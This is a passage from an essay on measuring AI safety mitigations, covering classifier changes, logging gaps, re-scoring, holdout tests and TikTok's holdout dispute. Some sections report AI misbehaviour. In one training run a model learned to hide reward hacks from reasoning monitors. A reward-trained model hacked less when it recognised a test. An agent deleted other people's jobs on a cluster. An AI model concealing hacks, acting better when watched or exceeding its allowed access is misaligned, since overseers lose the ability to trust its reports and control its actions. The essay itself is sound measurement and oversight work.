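An analyst who knows the rates can correct for this by dividing each count by its sampling rate, so that two cases at 0.2% become an estimate of 1,000. But the estimate will be very rough. If the sample contains two cases in an average month, about one month in seven will have none, and the true number in such a month could still be as high as about 1,500 (the upper limit at 95% confidence, assuming the monitor recognises every harmful action it examines).

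A gap in logging is worse than a low sampling rate because the analyst may not know about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors were giving feedback on Anthropic's models under a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the recording of flags. A chart of flags from this traffic would have shown zero for eleven months, as it would if nobody had attempted misuse. Once the classifiers and logging were back on, the first recorded flags would have looked like a sudden rise in misuse.

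Anthropic could check what had happened because it still had the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 searched every human message sent through the contractors' platforms and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Actual harm was therefore probably low, but the original zero was not evidence of that. If Anthropic had kept these transcripts for only 30 days, the review could have covered only about one of the eleven months.

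The discovery led Anthropic to raise its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and to conclude that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought. An incident elsewhere in the company supports that conclusion. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged ran an agent on a computing cluster, and the agents it started deleted many of other people's jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes it was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Where there are no logs, only incidents that cause visible damage are counted, so a mitigation that made the damage harder to notice would look as good as one that prevented it.

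### The January 2026 limits on Grok

Users can also move to places where outsiders can't count what they do, much as end-to-end encryption stopped Meta's scanners from reading some of its messages. This makes it hard to judge the effect of the limits xAI placed on its chatbot Grok in January 2026.

Grok has a public account on the social network X. Users could ask it to alter a photo of a real person, and it posted the result where anyone could see and count it. Requests to undress women and children surged after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, Grok generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that researchers found Grok had been producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

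On 9 January xAI restricted image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced that it had also stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. The next day The Washington Times (2026) mentioned several reports that the account could still do this, and TechSpot (2026) cited The Verge's finding that such edits were still possible in Britain.

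AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January. Euronews (2026) reported that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, and that users could still generate such images of people through Grok's website and its image tool, Grok Imagine. This is good evidence that the problem continued, but it can't show how much the limits reduced it, because the earlier figure is a number of images per hour and the later one is a share of a sample. If the limits had cut sexualised images by 90% and harmless ones by 95%, the sexualised share would have risen.

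Outsiders appear to have had no count of images made in the app, on the website or in private, before or after the limits. Some users who lost access on X may have moved there. Suppose people make 100,000 abusive images a day through the public account and 20,000 in the app. The limits stop 90% of those on the account, and half of the stopped requests move to the app. The public count drops by 90%, but the total drops only from 120,000 to 75,000, or 38%. If every stopped request had moved, the total wouldn't have changed at all. xAI runs all of these services, so it could use its own records to find out how many requests moved.

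The public count still matters because a sexualised picture posted in reply to a woman's own photo humiliates her in front of her followers. Removing it from public view reduces harm even if some users continue in private. But part of any fall after 9 January might have happened without the limits, since Musk's post had set off a fourteenfold surge and such surges usually fade.

### Requests that never reach the model

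Blocking a request before it reaches the model removes it from every figure based on the model's answers. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests a day, and the model refuses 900 and answers 100. The developer then installs a filter that blocks the 600 most obvious requests, all of which the model would have refused.

| Per day | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
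| Stopped by the filter | 0 | 600 |
| Refused by the model | 900 | 300 |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful requests in the log of answers and refusals | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share of those that got a harmful answer | 10% | 25% |

The filter prevented no harmful answers, but a developer who counts harmful requests in the log would report a 60% improvement. A developer who looks at how often the model complied would conclude that the model had become less safe.

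The compliance rate can also hide a real benefit. If the filter stopped 60% of the requests the model would have answered and 60% of those it would have refused, harmful answers would fall from 100 to 40. But the share of logged requests that got a harmful answer would stay at 10%, so the filter would seem useless. Dividing harmful answers by all harmful requests sent, including the blocked ones, gives a rate that stays at 10% with the useless filter and falls to 4% with the useful one. To calculate this rate, the developer has to record what the filter blocked and have someone check how much of it was really harmful.

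Some filters move a request to another model instead of refusing it. Fable 5's safeguards can redirect questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Redirecting even a small share of sessions could remove nearly all the harmful ones from Fable 5's record. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, for example, 5% of sessions is 50 times the number of harmful ones. Any harmful answers that followed would count against Opus 4.8, so evaluators would need to combine the figures for both models to tell whether users had received fewer of them.

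### When training changes the evidence

Some mitigations change the signs developers use to detect bad behavior. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for evidence of reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task as intended. If training penalizes a model for reasoning about shortcuts, the model may learn to avoid taking shortcuts or only learn not to mention them.

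Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the written reasoning was under this kind of pressure. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related wording in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

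Anyone tracking only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. Counting the hacks mentioned in the reasoning, instead of the words, would have reduced the error but not removed it. Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times at the start and mentioned 888 of those hacks. If hacks rose by 26%, there were 1,260 at the end, and the model mentioned 63.6% of them, or 801, so the count of mentioned hacks would have fallen by 10%. In the terms used earlier for classifiers, the sensitivity of the reasoning as a detector had dropped from 89% to 64%, although nobody had changed the software that read it.

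Google also examined a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, and hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. The pressure is therefore the likely cause of the fall in wording, rather than a general tendency for models to write less about shortcuts as training goes on. The comparison is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which may increase during this kind of training with or without a penalty. There were only two runs, one of them small, so the percentages could be quite different for another model.

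Developers can apply such pressure by accident. Anthropic found that the written reasoning had influenced rewards during the training of several Claude models, thezvi reports. It estimated that this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview, and it believes that Mythos Preview's reasoning became substantially less useful for monitoring as a result. If Mythos Preview's reasoning contained fewer suspicious passages than that of Opus 4.6, that alone wouldn't show whether the newer model was better behaved or merely less open.

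### Tests that the model recognises

Test scores can become unrepresentative in a similar way if a model recognises that it is taking a test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. The measured rate is then an average of two rates:

measured rate = r × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − r) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose two models misbehave 10% of the time when they think a task is real and 2% of the time when they recognise it as a test. The older model recognises 20% of the test questions as tests and misbehaves on 8.4% of all the questions. The newer one recognises 70% and misbehaves on 4.4%. Misbehaviour seems to have fallen by almost half, though both models misbehave equally often in ordinary use.

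Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains evidence that recognition can have this effect. An experimental version of Opus 4.8, trained to pursue rewards, hacked often on a coding test called ImpossibleCode. When researchers presented the same test as an evaluation of reward hacking, the model hacked significantly less and often reasoned that not hacking was the desired behavior. The change in presentation made no significant difference to the model before that training.

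Anthropic had trained this model to be an extreme case, so the result doesn't show how much recognition distorts the scores of released models. In its own risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A developer who compares two models can at least check whether the newer one refers more often to being tested, though a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

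## Holding the measurement fixed

A company can avoid many of these false effects by judging old and new records in the same way. The earlier classifier example shows how the methods for doing this differ in what they need and how much of the error they remove. In that example, switching to a new classifier lowered flags from 190 to 135 per 100,000 conversations while the number of harmful conversations stayed at 100. Suppose that on the day of the switch the company also introduces a mitigation that really cuts harmful conversations to 68. The new classifier then flags 108 conversations, of which 58 are harmful and 50 are false alarms.

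| Per 100,000 conversations | Before the mitigation | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 68 | 32% |
| Flags, old classifier before and new one after | 190 | 108 | 43% |
| Flags, old classifier throughout | 190 | 161 | 15% |
| Flags, new classifier throughout | 135 | 108 | 20% |

The company's chart would show the 43% fall, which is larger than the real one. Using one classifier throughout removes the false success but makes the measured fall too small.

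### Freezing the classifier, prompt, threshold and policy

The most direct way for a company to keep a year's figures comparable is to use the same classifier version, threshold and policy text all year. If a language model does the grading, its version, prompt and settings must stay the same too. This needn't hold back safety work, because the company can use a newer classifier to find and block misuse while running the old one only for the statistics.

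The threshold has to be a fixed score. If a company instead sends its reviewers the 200 highest-scoring conversations each day, because that is all they can handle, the number of flags will be 200 whatever happens to misuse.

Freezing the measurement requires planning, since someone has to decide before the switch to keep the old version running. It may also become impossible if the company grades with another firm's language model and that firm retires the version.

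A frozen grader can repeat the same mistake every quarter, which makes its figures consistent but wrong. It can also make more errors on one model than on another, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its error rates separately for each system. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint about AI models that judge other models, arguing that some of the card's reassuring conclusions rely on comparisons or evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt.

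### Re-scoring old records

Re-scoring means running one version of a classifier or grader over both old and new records. A company can do this without having planned it before the switch, as long as it kept the records. In the example, the company would run its new classifier over conversations from before the mitigation, get 135 flags, and compare them with the 108 from after it. It could also run the old classifier over the newer conversations, get 161 flags, and compare them with the earlier 190. Flags fall in both comparisons, so the choice of classifier did not create the fall.

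The equivalent for a safety test is to rerun the older models whenever the test changes. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports doing this for a test of cybersecurity safeguards. A language model without safeguards plays the attacker and tries to get the protected model to help with a task such as encrypting a victim's files. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times, see which requests are blocked, and go back and try another approach. An automated check then determines whether the attack achieved its goal.

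Since its previous report, Anthropic had removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, switched to a newer model for the grader that looks for cheating, and settled on eight runs per model. Any of these changes could have affected the score. Anthropic therefore ran the revised test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 as well as Fable 5.1, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

Rerunning older models also shows how much a change to the test has shifted scores. Anthropic updated the software for a test of social bias before the September card. On questions with a clear answer, Opus 5's accuracy moved from 81.6% in July to 82.1%, and Mythos 5's from 84.5% to 84.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 89.9%, almost six points above Mythos 5, and shifts of half a point or less can't explain that lead.

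The results for harmful requests on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, are harder to interpret. The table gives the share of harmful requests where the answer helped with the harm, according to the September card and Anthropic's July card for Opus 5.

| Model on Claude.ai | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1.49% | 0.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 1.46% | 1.46% |
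| Sonnet 5 | 0.80% | 0.80% |

Comparing Fable 5's figure in the July card with Fable 5.1's in the September card gives a 68% fall in harmful answers. The September card's own figures for the two models show no improvement.

Anthropic attributes differences from earlier cards to "routine evaluation updates". But a change to the questions or the grader should have affected every model, and the figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are identical in both cards. Anthropic may have rerun the test only on Fable 5 and copied the other two models' figures. In that case the September table mixes two versions of the test, and Fable 5.1's large lead over Opus 5 is uncertain. Alternatively, Anthropic may have changed the standing instructions that Claude.ai gives Fable 5, which would be a real mitigation. A version number and a test date beside each figure would help readers tell these explanations apart.

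A company can also keep the records the same and vary the safeguard. For the September card, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. Because the sessions were the same, the difference must come from the safeguards. The number of blocked requests would therefore fall as customers moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, even if they kept asking for the same things.

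Re-scoring requires detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logged data from earlier work were insufficient. They warn that analysts often can't repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless the logs are very granular. For attack tests, the logs need to include every response and the settings that produced it, as well as the final score.

### What deletion leaves to re-score

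Privacy rules limit re-scoring because a new classifier needs the text of the old conversations. If only the scores were stored, researchers can change the threshold but not the classifier. The amount of text available also depends on the model. Fable models came with a 30-day storage requirement, while Opus 5 has no such requirement for general access, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Claude Opus 5*.

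Re-scoring can give the wrong answer when companies delete ordinary conversations but keep flagged ones for longer, as Anthropic does for API customers. Suppose that, of every 100,000 conversations from before the mitigation, only the 190 that the old classifier flagged survive. If the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, the new classifier flags about 77 of those 190: 85% of the 90 harmful ones and almost none of the 100 false alarms. The recent records are still complete, and the new classifier flags 108 per 100,000 of them. Flags seem to have risen by about 40%, even though harm fell by 32%.

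The company can correct this by running the recent records through the same filter and counting only conversations that both classifiers flag. It would find 77 before the mitigation and 52 after, which gives the correct fall of 32%. In practice the two classifiers would share some false alarms, so the measured fall would be smaller.

User deletions cause a similar problem. Users have had more time to delete older conversations, and people who misuse a chatbot may be more likely to delete theirs. The earlier period would then look safer than it was, and re-scoring it would understate the mitigation's benefit.

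Keeping a random sample of conversations for several years would solve most of this, but it would intrude on users' privacy. To preserve 100 harmful conversations in the example, the company would have to keep 99,900 harmless ones, many of them personal. A less intrusive option is to run both classifiers on live traffic for a while and keep only the totals.

### Overlap periods and linked series

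During an overlap period, the company runs both the old and new measurements on the same records. It then divides the new count by the old one and multiplies its earlier figures by that ratio, which in the example is 135 ÷ 190, or 0.71. This links the two series without requiring any old conversations.

Health statisticians have used this method for decades. Countries classify deaths with the International Classification of Diseases, and the United States switched from its ninth to its tenth revision in 1999. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) measured the effect of the switch by comparing the cause assigned under each revision for 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, 80% of that year's total.

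Influenza and pneumonia, one of the leading causes of death, had a ratio of 0.70. Pneumonia often follows another illness, and the new rules more often count that other illness as the underlying cause. The recorded number of deaths from influenza and pneumonia therefore fell by 30%, with no change in who died or why. Counts for other causes rose, including septicemia, which went from 17,791 deaths to 21,258 on the same certificates, a ratio of 1.19.

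In Washington State, recorded deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell from 1,717 in 1998 to 1,258 in 1999, or 27%. If a vaccination campaign had started in January 1999, it would have seemed very effective without the ratio. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, 0.70, gives 1,202, so deaths rose by about 5%. Massachusetts found a rise of 8% after the same correction. Nationally, the CDC, the main US public health agency, reported a 2.5% fall in the death rate.

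Linking is less precise when the overlap is small. If the company in the example tests both classifiers on 100,000 conversations and their errors are unrelated, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.83, so the linked fall could be between 6% and 32%. With a million conversations, the linked fall would be between 16% and 24%.

A ratio also describes only the net effect on the records used to calculate it. The ratio for cancer deaths was 1.01, but Anderson and colleagues found that a substantial number of deaths had moved into the category and others had moved out. Similarly, a new classifier could flag the same total as the old one while catching more fraud and less violence. The CDC warns that the national ratios may not suit particular age groups, races or sexes, because their mix of causes may differ. An AI company should be similarly careful when applying a ratio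 from English conversations to Hindi ones.

A mitigation also changes the mix, so it matters whether the overlap comes before or after the mitigation. After the mitigation in the example, the old classifier flags 161 conversations and the new one flags 108, a ratio of 0.67 instead of 0.71. Linking with 0.67 gives a fall of 15%, while linking with 0.71 gives 20%.

Neither figure is close to the true 32%, because every count includes a large and nearly constant number of false alarms. About 50 of the new classifier's flags are false alarms both before and after the mitigation. Removing them leaves 85 and 58, a fall of 32%. Linking therefore removes the false success, but measuring the size of the fall correctly also requires finding out which flags are correct.

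### Blind labels on a random sample

A company can hold the measurement fixed by having the same reviewers label a random sample of conversations from both periods under one unchanged guide. It should mix the conversations together and have the reviewers label them over the same few weeks, without knowing when each one took place. Comparing last year's labels with this year's is weaker, even if the guide is the same, because reviewers' standards may have drifted.

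Removing timestamps isn't enough to hide the date, because conversations mention recent events and a new model may write in a recognisably different style. If the aim is to measure what users ask for, reviewers can read only the users' messages. The company can also ask reviewers to guess which period each conversation comes from. If they guess no better than chance, knowledge of the date probably didn't influence their labels.

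The main obstacle is that harmful conversations are rare. Suppose reviewers label 100,000 conversations from each period without error and find 100 harmful ones before the mitigation and 68 after it. The true fall could still be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. Real reviewers would also make mistakes, and if they labelled one in every 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they would add about 100 false alarms to each period.

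Combining re-scoring with blind labels requires far fewer labels. The company runs the new classifier over both sets of 100,000 conversations and gives reviewers only the 135 and 108 that it flags, in random order. The reviewers find that 85 and 58 of these are harmful. The estimated fall is again 32%, with a range of about 5% to 51%, which is nearly as precise as before with 243 labels instead of 200,000.

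This shortcut works only if the classifier misses the same share of harmful conversations in both periods. To check this, reviewers also need to label some conversations it did not flag, preferably including many that scored just below the threshold. The company must then weight the results so that those just below the threshold don't count too heavily.

Blind labels would also help with Anthropic's test of harmful requests. Without Claude.ai's standing instructions, the grader counted 5.3% of Fable 5.1's answers as harmful, compared with 3.1% of Fable 5's. But the grading is deliberately strict, and many of the answers about illegal drugs that counted as harmful actively discouraged drug use. Reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each answer could determine how much of the difference matters.

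### When a frozen classifier goes stale

A serious objection to holding the measurement fixed is that misuse changes. People find new wording, tricks and purposes, and an old classifier detects less of the misuse each month. The count then falls because the classifier is out of date.

Suppose there is no mitigation in the example and 100 conversations are still harmful, but in half of them users have switched to wording that the old classifier catches only 30% of the time. The classifier now flags 45 harmful conversations with the old wording, 15 with the new wording and 100 harmless ones, for a total of 160. It flagged 161 after the real mitigation, so the frozen series looks almost the same whether a mitigation prevented a third of the harm or did nothing.

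A mitigation can itself make the classifier stale. If a filter blocks certain phrases, persistent users will try others, which the frozen classifier may also miss. Harm may then go undetected just when the company is looking for evidence that the mitigation worked.

The usual answer to this objection is to publish two series together, a fixed one from the frozen classifier and a current one from the latest version, with an overlap period at each update. Massachusetts did something similar when it charted its death rates with and without the correction. If the current classifier recognises the old and new wording equally well, the two series give different results in the two cases:

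| Change in flags | Fixed series | Current series |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation prevents 32% of harm | −15% | −20% |
| Mitigation does nothing, but users change their wording | −16% | 0% |

If only the fixed series falls, there is therefore reason to suspect that misuse has changed form. A fall in both series is better evidence of success, although both would also fall if users found wording that neither version detected. Labelling a random sample of conversations, including unflagged ones, can reveal such misuse.

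The latest classifier may miss older kinds of misuse if its developers trained it mostly on recent misuse. Re-scoring old data with it would then make the past look safer than it was. Running both the old and the latest classifier on data from both periods would help reveal this.

Labelling guides also go out of date, for example when a new kind of scam appears. Reviewers can then judge each conversation under both the old guide and an updated one. Labels made under the old guide show the trend, and those made under the new one give the best estimate of current harm.

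### What a notice of a break should contain

A break in series is much less harmful if the publisher explains it where people get the data. When NHTSA changed its crash-reporting rules in June 2025, its web page explained most of what a reader needs to know about the change. The table describes the page as it was when the data ran to 15 August 2025.

| What a reader needs | What NHTSA provided |
|---|---|
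| The date the change took effect | 16 June 2025, as well as the date of the announcement, 24 April |
| What changed | A list of six changes, including the damage threshold and the rule on duplicate reports |
| Old and new data kept apart | Separate files, with the older ones in an archive |
| Known errors | A warning that companies had sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance |
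| Definitions that match the new data | Only the definitions from the previous version of the order |
| The same events counted under both rules | Nothing |

Separate files make it difficult to join the two series by accident. But without a count of the same period under both sets of rules, nobody can tell how much of a later change comes from the new rules. NHTSA could have asked companies to report under both for a few months, though this would have conflicted with its aim of reducing paperwork. It might also have been able to apply the damage threshold to older reports, if they described the damage in enough detail.

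The health agencies did better on this point. The Wisconsin health department's *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* shows how to use the ratios by multiplying the 317 septicemia deaths of 1998 by 1.19 before comparing them with the 1999 count. The department's *Caution on Assessing Trends in Causes of Death* warns that the new coding can hide real changes as well as create false ones. The Missouri Department of Health's *International Classification of Diseases* lists the causes with the most striking breaks, including Alzheimer's disease, where the new rules added at least 55%.

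Publishers also need to record corrections, so that anyone who copied an old figure can find out why it changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a dated changelog. The entry for 2 September 2025 corrects the results of a coding test. According to the entry, the right numbers had already appeared in another document on 5 August, so the two documents disagreed for four weeks.

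An AI company's notice can be short and still useful. The company in the example could state that on 1 June it replaced its classifier and introduced a mitigation. It would add that, on the same million conversations from May, the old classifier flagged 1,900 and the new one 1,350, and that reviewers upheld 900 of the old classifier's flags and 850 of the new one's. An outsider could use the flag counts to link the series from before and after the change, and the upheld counts to remove the false alarms.

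## Holdout groups and staggered launches

Judging all records with one classifier removes the effect of switching classifiers, but other things also change from month to month. A news story may set off copycat requests, a large customer may leave, or users may find wording that the classifier misses. A holdout is a randomly chosen group of accounts that doesn't receive the mitigation but goes through the same measurement as the accounts that do. Comparing the two groups keeps these changes from being mistaken for an effect of the mitigation, as long as they affect both groups equally.

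To run a holdout test, the company randomly assigns every account to the holdout or the treated group, and switches the mitigation on only for the treated group. It handles conversations from both groups in the same weeks, using the same logs, classifier, review queue and deadlines, and reviewers don't know which group a conversation came from. The company then compares the rate of harm in the two groups, counting every account in its original group, including accounts it has since banned.

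Because the mitigation is assigned at random, large groups start out nearly identical. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a guide based on thousands of experiments at Microsoft, explains that outside influences such as the season or other product launches affect both groups equally. Any difference between the groups should then come from the mitigation or from chance.

As in the earlier example of a company that split its users in half, a measurement change that affects both groups equally can't create a difference between them, but it can change the size of a real one. With q as the share of conversations flagged and p as the share that are truly harmful, the classifier formula gives:

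q(holdout) − q(treated) = [p(holdout) − p(treated)] × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the mitigation does nothing, the bracket is zero. If it works, the last factor determines how much of the difference the classifier detects. A perfect classifier detects all of it, and one that flags conversations at random detects none.

### Two groups and two classifiers

A company that changes its classifier and launches a mitigation on the same day can measure both effects by running both classifiers on both groups. With the classifiers and the mitigation from the earlier example, it would get these results:

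| Flags per 100,000 conversations | Old classifier | New classifier | Change between classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 190 | 135 | −29% |
| Treated group | 161 | 108 | −33% |
| Difference between groups | −15% | −20% | |

Each row compares two classifiers on the same conversations, so it shows the measurement change. Each column compares two groups under the same classifier, so it shows the mitigation's effect. The company's ordinary chart would show a 43% fall, from 190 to 108 diagonally across the table, which combines the two.

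Re-scoring produced the same four numbers, but its two rows covered different periods. Here both rows cover the same weeks, so a seasonal dip or a general change in users' wording can't explain the gap between them.

Both columns still understate the true fall of 32% because they include false alarms. Subtracting the treated group's flags from the holdout's removes the false alarms and leaves a difference of 29 flags under the old classifier and 27 under the new one. Dividing these by the last factor in the formula, which is 0.899 for the old classifier and 0.8495 for the new one, gives about 32 prevented conversations per 100,000 in both cases. To express this as a percentage, the company also needs the number of harmful conversations in the holdout, here 100, which it can estimate by having people label a sample.

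### Records that go missing from one group

Comparing a treated group with a holdout can falsely show success if the mitigation changes only the treated group's records. In an experiment on Skype, Microsoft's calling service, a new screen for rating calls seemed to raise users' ratings by 8%. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) explains that a bug had prevented apps in the treated group from submitting poor ratings. When the team fixed the bug and repeated the experiment, they found no statistically significant difference between the screens.

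The same thing could happen with AI misuse. Suppose the mitigation in the table does nothing except keep 32 of every 100 harmful conversations out of the treated group's log. All four numbers would be the same as if it had prevented those conversations. Using two classifiers doesn't help, because both read the same incomplete log. A filter could have a similar effect if treated users learn from it to avoid words that the classifiers recognise.

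Gupchup and colleagues show that even if both groups lose the same share of records, the result is biased when the treatment works differently on the users whose records are missing. In another Skype experiment, on video quality, more than 10% of the relevant records were missing and the groups showed no difference. The team couldn't tell whether the change had failed or the missing data had hidden its effect.

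Checking the group sizes catches some of these problems. If a company splits its accounts evenly and the analysis contains 296,000 from the holdout but only 293,000 from the treated group, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 experiments. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on the MSN homepage in which adding pictures to a slideshow seemed to reduce engagement. The treated group was smaller than expected because some people had become so active that bot-filtering software excluded them. After the team adjusted the software, the test showed a large increase in engagement.

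A mitigation that bans accounts can cause the opposite error. If the analyst includes only accounts that are still active, the treated group loses its worst users while the holdout keeps them. The analyst therefore has to count banned accounts too.

### Misusers who move between groups

A holdout also relies on the assumption that treating one account doesn't affect the behavior of another. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Designing A/B tests in a collaboration network* (2018) explains that it fails on Google's cloud service, where developers share projects. The assumption can also fail for AI misuse, because a blocked user may try again from another account.

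Suppose a treated group and a holdout group of equal size would each have 1,000 harmful conversations without the mitigation. The mitigation stops 400 of them in the treated group, but the users behind 200 of those switch to holdout accounts and have the conversations there. The holdout group now has 1,200 harmful conversations and the treated group has 600, so the mitigation seems to cut harm by 50%. If every account had the mitigation, the cut would be 40%.

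This error is larger when the holdout is small. If a service has 100,000 harmful conversations, a 1% holdout might contain 1,000 of them. A mitigation that cuts harm by 40% stops 39,600 of the other 99,000. If 1% of the stopped conversations reappear in the holdout, its count rises from 1,000 to 1,396, and the mitigation seems to cut harm by 57%.

The benefit can also spread to the holdout. If a mitigation stops treated accounts from writing scam messages, people in the holdout will receive fewer scams too, so comparing the number of victims in each group will understate the benefit. McMenamin describes this problem in social networks and suggests assigning whole communities at random instead of individual users. An AI company could assign whole organisations, or keep accounts that share a payment card in the same group. This would leave fewer independent units to compare, so the result would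 be less precise.

A gradual rollout can reveal whether the groups affect each other. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) proposes a test that uses data from each step of the rollout. For example, if blocked misusers are switching to unprotected accounts, the gap between the groups should grow as the mitigation reaches more accounts and more misusers switch. Choosing a better design is harder. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have developed many designs for particular kinds of interference but have rarely studied how to choose between them when the kind is uncertain. Companies dealing with determined misusers will often be unsure which kind they face.

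### How many accounts a holdout needs

Serious misuse is rare, so a holdout has to be large. Suppose people misuse 5 in every 10,000 accounts each month, and the mitigation cuts this by 30%, to 3.5. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the cut (statisticians call this 80% power), using a two-sided test that gives a false positive 5% of the time when the mitigation does nothing. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the usual formula is:

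accounts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The company needs about 296,000 accounts per group. It should expect 148 misused accounts in the holdout and 104 in the treated group, so its conclusion depends on a difference of 44 accounts.

| Accounts misused without the mitigation | True cut | Accounts needed per group |
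|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | 50% | 94,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 30% | 296,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 10% | 3.0 million |
| 5 in 100,000 | 30% | 3.0 million |

The calculation uses accounts instead of conversations because one persistent misuser can produce hundreds of conversations, which are not independent evidence. It also assumes perfect detection. If the classifier wrongly flags another 5 accounts in 10,000 in both groups, the company needs about 645,000 accounts per group. Having people check the flags could therefore halve the number of accounts needed.

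A company that runs a smaller test may find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that the mitigation failed. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an MSN experiment in which page views rose by 0.5%, a meaningful amount for such a site. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. For the rarest harms, such as serious attempts to build a biological weapon, no service has enough users for a holdout to work, even if running one were ethical.

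The two groups don't have to be the same size. If nearly everyone gets the mitigation, a holdout of about 175,000 accounts, less than 1% of a service with 20 million users, is enough to detect the 30% cut. Making the treated group even larger barely reduces the holdout size needed, because most of the random variation comes from the holdout.

### The dispute over TikTok's holdout

A holdout leaves some people without a protection that others have. In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop showing people one harmful video after another, but it kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, describes a confidential 2023 company document that explains the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core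 metrics. According to the document, the company randomly placed a 16-year-old boy in the holdout in January 2022, and his account received thousands of videos about sadness, hopelessness and suicide. He died by suicide within a month.

TikTok said it was deeply committed to users' safety and continued to invest in it. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal accepted that "testing for effectiveness is common practice". They objected that TikTok had been trying to find out how much engagement it would lose by making users safer, and that the holdout included minors. They also asked what the experiment had found about the safeguard's effectiveness. Comparing the two groups could show whether the safeguard reduced exposure to such videos, although nobody can tell from one death whether the safeguard would have prevented it.

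The best argument for a holdout is that nobody knows in advance whether a safeguard works. It might do nothing, or it might do harm, for example by cutting off a distressed user who would have accepted help. If a company gives everyone a useless safeguard and credits it for a drop in a flawed statistic, it may never look for a better one. This argument is much weaker when there is good evidence that the safeguard works, when the harm is irreversible, or when the people at risk are children. It also doesn't justify withholding protection just to measure engagement, which would put people at risk to answer a commercial question.

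The size of the holdout also matters. Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026) reports that TikTok's review recommended shrinking the holdout to below 1%. To see what this would change, suppose a harm affects 5 users in 10,000 and a safeguard prevents 30% of cases.

| Users in the holdout | Extra people harmed | Smallest cut the test would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
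| 175,000 | 26 | 30% |
| 1.5 million | 225 | 10% |
| 15 million | 2,250 | 3% |

The largest holdout harms ten times as many people as the middle one, and the company gains only the ability to detect cuts between 3% and 10%. Few decisions about a safety feature depend on detecting cuts that small.

Informing users doesn't fully solve the ethical problem. McKinley, writing about experiments on websites, warns that people who know which group they are in can deliberately distort the result. A company could still exclude minors, tell users that it runs such tests and let them opt out, without revealing who is in which group. It should also decide beforehand when to end the test. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false positives. They mention statistical methods that adjust for the extra checks. These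 let a company end a holdout early once the treated group is clearly safer.

### Holdouts that expose fewer people

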